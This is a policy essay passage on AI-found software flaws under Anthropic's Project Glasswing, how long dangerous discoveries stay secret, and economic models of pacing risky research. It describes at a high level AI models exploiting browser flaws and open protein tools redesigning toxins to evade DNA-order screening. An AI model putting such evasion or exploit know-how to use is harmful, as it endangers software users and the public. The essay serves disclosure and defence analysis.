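By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, fixing 532 in a little over five months, or about 100 a month. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years, as long as the encryption replacement in the example above. The actual wait should be shorter, because some reports are wrong and some describe flaws that maintainers won't bother to fix. Even so, a flaw can be patched in three months only if an engineer is free to write the patch, and many maintainers are volunteers.

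In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. An average taken that early could include only flaws already patched, so it left out the slow cases. Anthropic also said that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck also compares its 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws, most of which nobody had reported to a maintainer.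 Its figure therefore understates maintainers' response, but even the higher figure is low. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to its models and VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

Some of the reports wasted maintainers' time. Of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a tool that transfers data over the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to judge the other nine. Mythos Preview also tended to overrate the severity of flaws. It rated eight of 27 flaws with official identifiers as critical, but only one of the eight kept that rating after review, according to figures compiled by the security company Echo and reported by Help Net Security. The model could read the code but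 often couldn't determine what access an attacker would need before exploiting a flaw.

Projects can also stop keeping flaws secret because they receive too many reports. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many from all sources. That may be a sensible way for a small project to save its attention for serious flaws, but maintainers no longer have time to fix the others before attackers can read about them.

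Organizations that fix their own code have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The wider results are harder to judge. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Including Anthropic's own discoveries, more than 33,000 flaws were serious, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches. But only 33 organizations supplied figures, and Todd notes that fewer than half of those surveyed said how many flaws they had patched, so outsiders can't calculate what share remains open.

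Few of the flaws seem to have helped attackers so far. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly listed flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. This suggests the early alarm about Mythos was exaggerated, at least for the flaws that became public. But the list excludes flaws that are still secret, and a careful attacker may use a flaw without anyone noticing. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, told Todd that attackers choose flaws for their reach, cost and value.

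### When other models caught up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Its own restriction ended sooner, when it announced Fable 5, a version of its Mythos class, on 9 June, two months after the launch. Fable 5's successor is open to everyone but has extra restrictions on cybersecurity work. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that security teams could use the less restricted model through one of Anthropic's products. It also announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

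OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, five months after Glasswing began, and kept the model's most dangerous cyber skills for vetted defenders, much as Anthropic had done. The first rival to catch up therefore chose to protect the head start. The policy has not yet faced the harder test of a developer releasing an equally capable model without such restrictions, perhaps with weights that anybody can download. If that had happened in November, anyone who looked could have found the thousands of reported flaws that nobody had patched.

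In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the idea that Anthropic had much of a lead. He says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. He is probably right about ordinary flaws, since Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of them. There is better evidence that Mythos leads at turning flaws into attacks. In Anthropic's own test on known flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, while the company's previous best model succeeded in two. Anthropic removed some of the browser's defences for the test, and nobody has repeated it independently. But Britain's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

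If Schneier is right about ordinary flaws, the secrecy did very little to hide them from attackers, who already had tools that could find them. Withholding the model did more to delay the difficult attacks.

### Screening orders for redesigned proteins

In at least one case in biology, defenders finished first. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, wondered whether freely available AI tools could redesign toxins to evade the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. A redesigned toxin would have a different protein sequence but might still do the same damage, much as a paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence.

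In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked entirely on computers. They used open-source software to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins, then ran them through four commercial screening systems (heise online, *Study*). Thousands of variants got through, and some systems could not detect them reliably. After the companies improved their software, the systems detected an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work like the originals.

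The team kept the problem quiet during this work. Microsoft says that it followed the practice for unknown software flaws, and worked with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers to distribute a fix before publishing. The collaboration lasted ten months, and three of the four suppliers of screening software installed the update, according to a summary by Particle News. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, but part of the data and code is restricted. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization, releases that material only to applicants it approves, in tiers, so that they see only what their work requires.

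The head start was possible because just four suppliers could improve the protection for all their customers, whereas a weakness in encryption may require changes by thousands of organizations. The secrecy was also limited, because anybody with the same free software and the same idea could have repeated the work during those ten months, and an attacker who did so would have had no reason to announce it. Publication then gave everyone the idea, but restricting the data still avoids giving attackers a ready-made list of the variants that worked best.

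The fix is also incomplete. About 3% of the most worrying variants still get through, and the one supplier that didn't install the update leaves a larger gap. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would be harmful. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it is still difficult to predict which entirely new proteins could be dangerous.

### How long older secrets lasted

Scientists and governments have kept some important findings secret for years, though others escaped in weeks.

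| Finding | Known in secret | Known publicly | Hidden for | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases extra neutrons | Early 1939 | Spring 1939 | Weeks | Another team published |
| Plutonium | Early 1941 | August 1945 | About 4½ years | The US government revealed it after bombing Japan |
| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | Academics rediscovered it |
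| A method equivalent to RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | Academics rediscovered it |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | Academics rediscovered it |

In early 1939, physicists needed to know whether splitting a uranium atom released enough neutrons to split others and keep a chain reaction going. Leo Szilard appealed to them to keep their results secret, which could work only if every group agreed. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway, and the Americans soon did the same.

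War made physicists more willing to keep results secret. From 1940, American scientists voluntarily held back papers on uranium, and reports on plutonium written in early 1941 did not appear in a journal until 1946. But in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start one. Spies supplied much of the detail. By the time the public learned about plutonium in 1945, the Soviet government, from which it mattered more to keep the secret, already knew.

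Public-key encryption was a protective invention, so hiding it had a different downside. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, described the idea in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks worked out a practical method in 1973. GCHQ made little use of either. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea independently in 1976, and three other academics published RSA the following year. GCHQ kept its earlier work secret until 1997, although after 1976 the secrecy protected only the fact that it had been first.

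Differential cryptanalysis breaks ciphers by studying how small differences between messages affect the encrypted results. IBM's researchers knew about it by 1974, while designing the cipher that became DES, the American standard. They strengthened DES against the attack and, after talking to the NSA, kept the reason secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990 and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in 1994.

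This is the most successful secret in the table, because DES protected its users even though its designers didn't explain the defence. But designers elsewhere had no warning, and Biham and Shamir's attack broke several versions of FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese company NTT published in 1987. The secrecy helped Americans who used DES and helped the NSA read messages sent with weaker ciphers, but it harmed the people who sent those messages.

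The table can't include secrets that are still hidden, so it may understate how long secrets last. But few people outside government studied cryptography in the 1970s, and none had an AI model to help. If ten times as much search effort made rediscovery ten times faster, 16 years would become about 19 months. The true ratio is unknown, but a company that expects an AI finding to stay secret as long as differential cryptanalysis did is very optimistic.

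### How long a finding can stay secret now

The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones gives a rough idea of how long ordinary attackers must wait for the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate it at months. But someone with a capable model must still choose the right problem and pay for enough attempts, so an obscure result might stay secret well after models that capable become common. A result that many people want, such as an attack on widely used encryption, is unlikely to stay secret as long.

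Other leading laboratories can make the same discovery without waiting for an open model. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in encryption in 2026, although they haven't said whether the weaknesses were the same. A clearer case is a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. The duplicate discovery was harmless because both finders wanted to fix the flaw.

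Nobody yet has a good public estimate of how often AI laboratories make the same discoveries. VulnCheck reports that the number of duplicates on Anthropic's list rose from two in early September to 1,670 by November, and takes this as a sign that others are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many were duplicates of the company's own other findings, in which case the figures reflect poor record-keeping more than competition.

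Someone can steal a secret instead of rediscovering it, and AI laboratories' security record is not reassuring. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff, but the public learned of it only when the *New York Times* reported it in 2024. That same year, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing hundreds of confidential files about AI. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which is encouraging but also shows how much was wrong at a company that takes security seriously.

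A finding is also easier to steal than a model. The weights of a leading model take up a lot of storage, so a company can limit how much data leaves its network and notice a large transfer. A mathematical attack might fit on a few pages, and someone who understands it can memorize the main idea.

Every person who learns a secret adds to the risk that it gets out. Suppose 50 people know about a finding, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking it or having it stolen from them. The secret has about a 61% chance of lasting one year (0.99^50) and a 13% chance of lasting four (0.99^200). With five people, the chance of lasting four years would be about 82%. But if the secret is a flaw in an encryption method used all over the world, five people can't replace the method themselves. They have to ask thousands of engineers to do it without telling them exactly what is wrong.

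## How fast to explore when the danger is unknown

Some secrets may last only months, while some defences take years to build, so how fast dangerous discoveries arrive matters a great deal. Most economic models of how fast to proceed describe a society deciding how quickly to adopt a risky technology, but much of the reasoning also applies to a laboratory deciding whether to pursue a line of research.

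### Going ahead, waiting or giving up

Suppose a line of research has a 10% chance of being catastrophic. It is worth $15 billion if it is safe and loses $200 billion if it is catastrophic. Waiting costs $2 billion and allows time for a test that catches 80% of dangerous cases and never raises a false alarm.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 200 | −6.5 |
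| Give up | No gain or loss | 0 |
| Wait for the test | 0.9 × 15 − 0.02 × 200 − 2 | 7.5 |
| Wait, but a rival goes ahead untested half the time | 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × (−6.5) | 0.5 |

Going ahead without the test is worse than giving up, even though the research is safe nine times out of ten. The test makes the research worthwhile by removing most of the possible loss, but it has to catch at least 42.5% of dangerous cases for waiting to beat giving up. False alarms also reduce the value of waiting, which would fall to 0.75 if the test wrongly stopped half of all safe projects.

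The four policies for governing the search rest on different assumptions about these inputs. Many supporters of open search doubt that people would learn much by waiting, and expect rivals to go ahead anyway. Danger thresholds depend on a good test. Government control is meant to keep rivals from acting alone. People who want to slow or stop research tend to think the possible loss is very large, or that extra time would lead to better tests and defences.

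### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater if the technology is more capable.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come. If *μ* is the current belief that one will, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the belief falls for as long as nothing happens:

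dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start *μ* at 20% and set *λ* at 5% a year. *μ* then falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

If the two technologies suit a sector equally well, it should switch when

N − O > μλη · [O / (ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N / (ρ − g_N)]

Here *N* and *O* are what the sector would produce with the new and old technologies, which improve at the rates *g_N* and *g_O*. The chance that the sector cannot switch back is *η*, the damage per unit of new output is *d*, and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster, including the forgone output of the old technology and the continuing damage from the new one.

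If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, this rule implies that about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years and 29% after 30. The rest should follow in just over another decade. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

In this model, people should adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse, and a technology with such a valuable future loses little of its total value if people adopt it a few years late. This result holds only when the damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

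The case for delay relies heavily on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognize many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that people might learn more from early use, or that early use might increase the risk.

### Learning by exploring

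*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption in a two-period model. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of use as a share of full scale. Using it at 40% of full scale gives a 40% chance of discovery, and not using it gives no chance.

Let *b* be the benefit in each period, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful, *μ* the chance that it is, and *δ* the weight on the second period. If people can stop using the technology once they discover the harm, going ahead at full scale is worth

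(b − μd) + δ(1 − μ)b

The first term is the expected result of the first period. The second is the benefit of continuing if the technology proves safe. Suppose the payoffs in the worked example apply to each of two equally weighted periods. The first period is then worth −6.5 and the second 13.5, so exploring is worth 7 in total. The project is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period because exploring is the only way to learn whether the technology is safe.

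But this assumes that people can end the harm after one period. If they cannot, going ahead at full scale is worth −13. A trial at 40% of full scale, followed by full use if it exposes no danger, is still worth about −4. If the chance of danger were 8% instead of 10%, the same trial would be worth about 0.8. When harm is irreversible, then, exploring in order to learn is worthwhile for pessimists only if their pessimism is slight.

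Gans compares the two ways of learning with a case in which nobody can learn. "Optimistic" here means expecting, before seeing any evidence, that the benefit will exceed the harm.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By waiting | No change in speed | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |
| By exploring | Faster | Slower if optimistic, sometimes faster if pessimistic |

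The model suits some harms better than others. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disrupted education and lost jobs as harms that are hard to assess without real-world use. Society can correct many of these, at least in part. Publishing a method for making a weapon is irreversible, so it belongs in the last column, where the case for speed is weakest.

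Dangerous findings also differ from both models because a company can explore without releasing anything. OpenAI and Anthropic learned about the weaknesses in encryption by searching for them, and waiting would not have revealed them. As far as anyone knows, the search harmed nobody. This kind of exploration gives people the knowledge Gans wants without the exposure he assumes, provided nobody steals the result. Exploring without exposure is harder in biology, where confirming a danger may require making the dangerous thing.

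*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small experiments instead of a pause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator decide whether a developer may release an AI system at once or must first test it in a restricted setting. If a test is required, the regulator would use the results to allow or forbid the release. This proposal is close to the waiting option in the worked example and has the same weakness, since a small test may miss harms that appear only at scale.

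### How much danger growth is worth

Neither of these models deals with human extinction, which ends all future benefits along with the harm. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should use an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. If the economy grows at a rate *g* and the yearly chance of extinction is *h*, people should stop when

v(c) = g / h

Here *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth $250,000 by a typical estimate and average annual consumption is about $40,000. Extra consumption becomes less valuable as people grow richer, so they have more to lose and less to gain from continuing to explore.

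If AI raises growth to 10% a year, the best choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called *γ*, which is higher when the value falls faster.

| γ | Best choice if the risk is 1% a year | Total risk of extinction | Best choice if the risk is 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer | 33% | Stop at once |
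| 2 | Use AI for 4.5 years and become 57% richer | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | Use AI for 2.4 years and become 27% richer | 2% | Stop at once |

At a risk of 2% a year, *g/h* is 5, which is below the American value of 6. A difference of one percentage point in yearly risk therefore separates 40 years of AI from none, and no expert can estimate the risk that precisely.

Jones also considers a one-time gamble when people first adopt AI. With *γ* at 2, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%, because the benefit of extra consumption has a limit. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk with 10% growth would rise to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

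Jones's models leave out learning and safety research. He says it may be best to delay AI while researchers can still reduce the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online post, adds the option to pause. In August 2025 its author corrected an error in the code and reported that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Why faster growth can lower total risk

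Jones assumes that people are safe if they stop exploring. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reply that the world already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, so stopping is dangerous too.

In their simplest model, the yearly risk *h* depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X), where *X* is the risk added up over all time:

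X = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ h(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The second form adds up the risk over levels of technology instead of years. The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator because faster progress means spending less time at each level. Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous period with a yearly risk of 0.1%. If the period lasts 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the period to 50 years and lowers the chance to about 4.9%.

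This helps only if the world eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it might, because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk would then rise at first and fall later, like pollution in some countries as they grow richer. In one simulation, civilization has about a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards, and a sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

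A different version of the model fits dangerous discoveries better. In Bostrom's urn of inventions, the danger comes from drawing a new ball, so it depends on how fast technology advances as well as how advanced it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly risk proportional to (dA/dt)^ζ. Dividing by the speed, as before, makes the total risk along a given path proportional to (dA/dt)^(ζ−1), if safety policy stays the same. When ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, because people draw the same balls, only sooner. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

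The case for speed therefore depends on whether drawing several balls at once is more dangerous than drawing them one at a time. For AI research it probably is. Reviewers can check only so many findings a month, and engineers can replace only so many systems, so a finding that arrives with many others is more likely to be missed or left unrepaired. This suggests that *ζ* is above 1, though nobody has estimated it.

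In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is usually positive and "may easily be high". They also accept, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth raises the risk from new discoveries if that risk increases more than proportionally with the growth rate. In that case, the safest growth rate is finite, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

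The argument also assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates but safety measures do not, and the chance of survival falls to zero. AI is likely to speed up mathematics and software much more than vaccine trials or the replacement of old equipment, so its effect may be closer to this example than to their main result. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version of the model, calls the model's risk equation "a vast simplification" with little evidence behind it.

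### When rivals do not wait

In the worked example, a rival reduces the value of waiting but never makes going ahead the better choice. If the rival is certain to proceed untested, waiting and going ahead are both worth −6.5. If there is any chance that the rival will hold back, waiting is better. Waiting has a positive value as long as the chance that the rival goes ahead is below about 54%.

These figures count the losses to everyone, but a company may count only its own. Suppose it receives the whole benefit but bears a tenth of the damage, so it loses 20 instead of 200 in a catastrophe. Going ahead is then worth 11.5 to the company, and waiting is worth 11.1. It will skip the test even with no rivals, and a prize for finishing first would give it more reason to. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that ignore part of the damage also adopt the technology too quickly.

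In principle, a tax equal to the damage that developers ignore would correct this. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that such a tax fails when developers and regulators disagree about the risk, because the regulator cannot see what each developer believes. In a later paper, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so liability is least useful for the worst hazards.

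### Measurements and guesses

Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life | About 6 years of consumption | Estimates from how people treat ordinary risks |
| Extra growth from AI | 0.6 to 8 percentage points a year | Forecasts at the low end, an assumption at the high end |
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% in the example, 20% in Acemoglu and Lensman | Expert opinion and guesses |
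| Size of the loss | 200 in the example | Guess |
| Share of dangers a test catches | 80% in the example | Measured for some known hazards only |
| Cost of waiting | 2 in the example | Partly known to companies, a guess for society |
| Chance that a rival goes ahead | 50% in the example | Guess |
| Effect of speed on danger (ζ) | Varies | Guess |

Acemoglu and Lensman took their 20% from a survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk, then doubled it to include lesser disasters. The survey measured experts' beliefs rather than the risk itself. Jones says his yearly risk figures are "completely made up".

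Researchers can measure how well a test detects hazards when they know the right answers. They could do this for the software that screens DNA orders because they had designed the altered toxins themselves. They cannot count how many hazards a test missed if nobody has thought of those hazards.

There is better evidence on the losses from waiting. A company can measure the computing power its precautions use, as OpenAI did in August 2026, and estimate the revenue it loses from a delay. But nobody has measured what the public loses when a useful medicine or software fix arrives later.

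### If nobody can state the probability

Critics object that these models require a probability of disaster, which nobody has for a new kind of danger. Unlike car accidents, a new danger has no past cases to count. Gans himself says in his column that people's estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity can vary from day to day. Using such a guess in a formula may make it look more reliable than it is.

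Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking instead of assuming what the risk is. People then only need to judge whether the real risk is above or below that cutoff. In the worked example, going ahead is best if the chance of catastrophe is below 1.25%, waiting is best between 1.25% and about 24%, and giving up is best above that. Two people who put the risk at 3% and 20% can still agree to wait.

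Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest result is that if risk depends only on the level of technology, faster progress never raises total risk, whatever the risk at each level. Applying this result still requires judging whether the danger comes from having technologies or from discovering them, because if it comes from discovering them, faster progress can raise total risk.

Cutoffs help when the other numbers are fairly certain, which they are not for AI. In Jones's single gamble with 10% growth, the acceptable risk ranges from 1.9% to 29%, depending on whether *γ* is 2 or 3 and whether AI lengthens lives. Many experts' estimates fall inside that range. The worked example is just as sensitive to the size of the loss. If the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000 instead of 200, waiting would be best only at risks between about 0.1% and 3%. The two people who had agreed to wait would then disagree,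 because giving up would be best at a risk of 20%.
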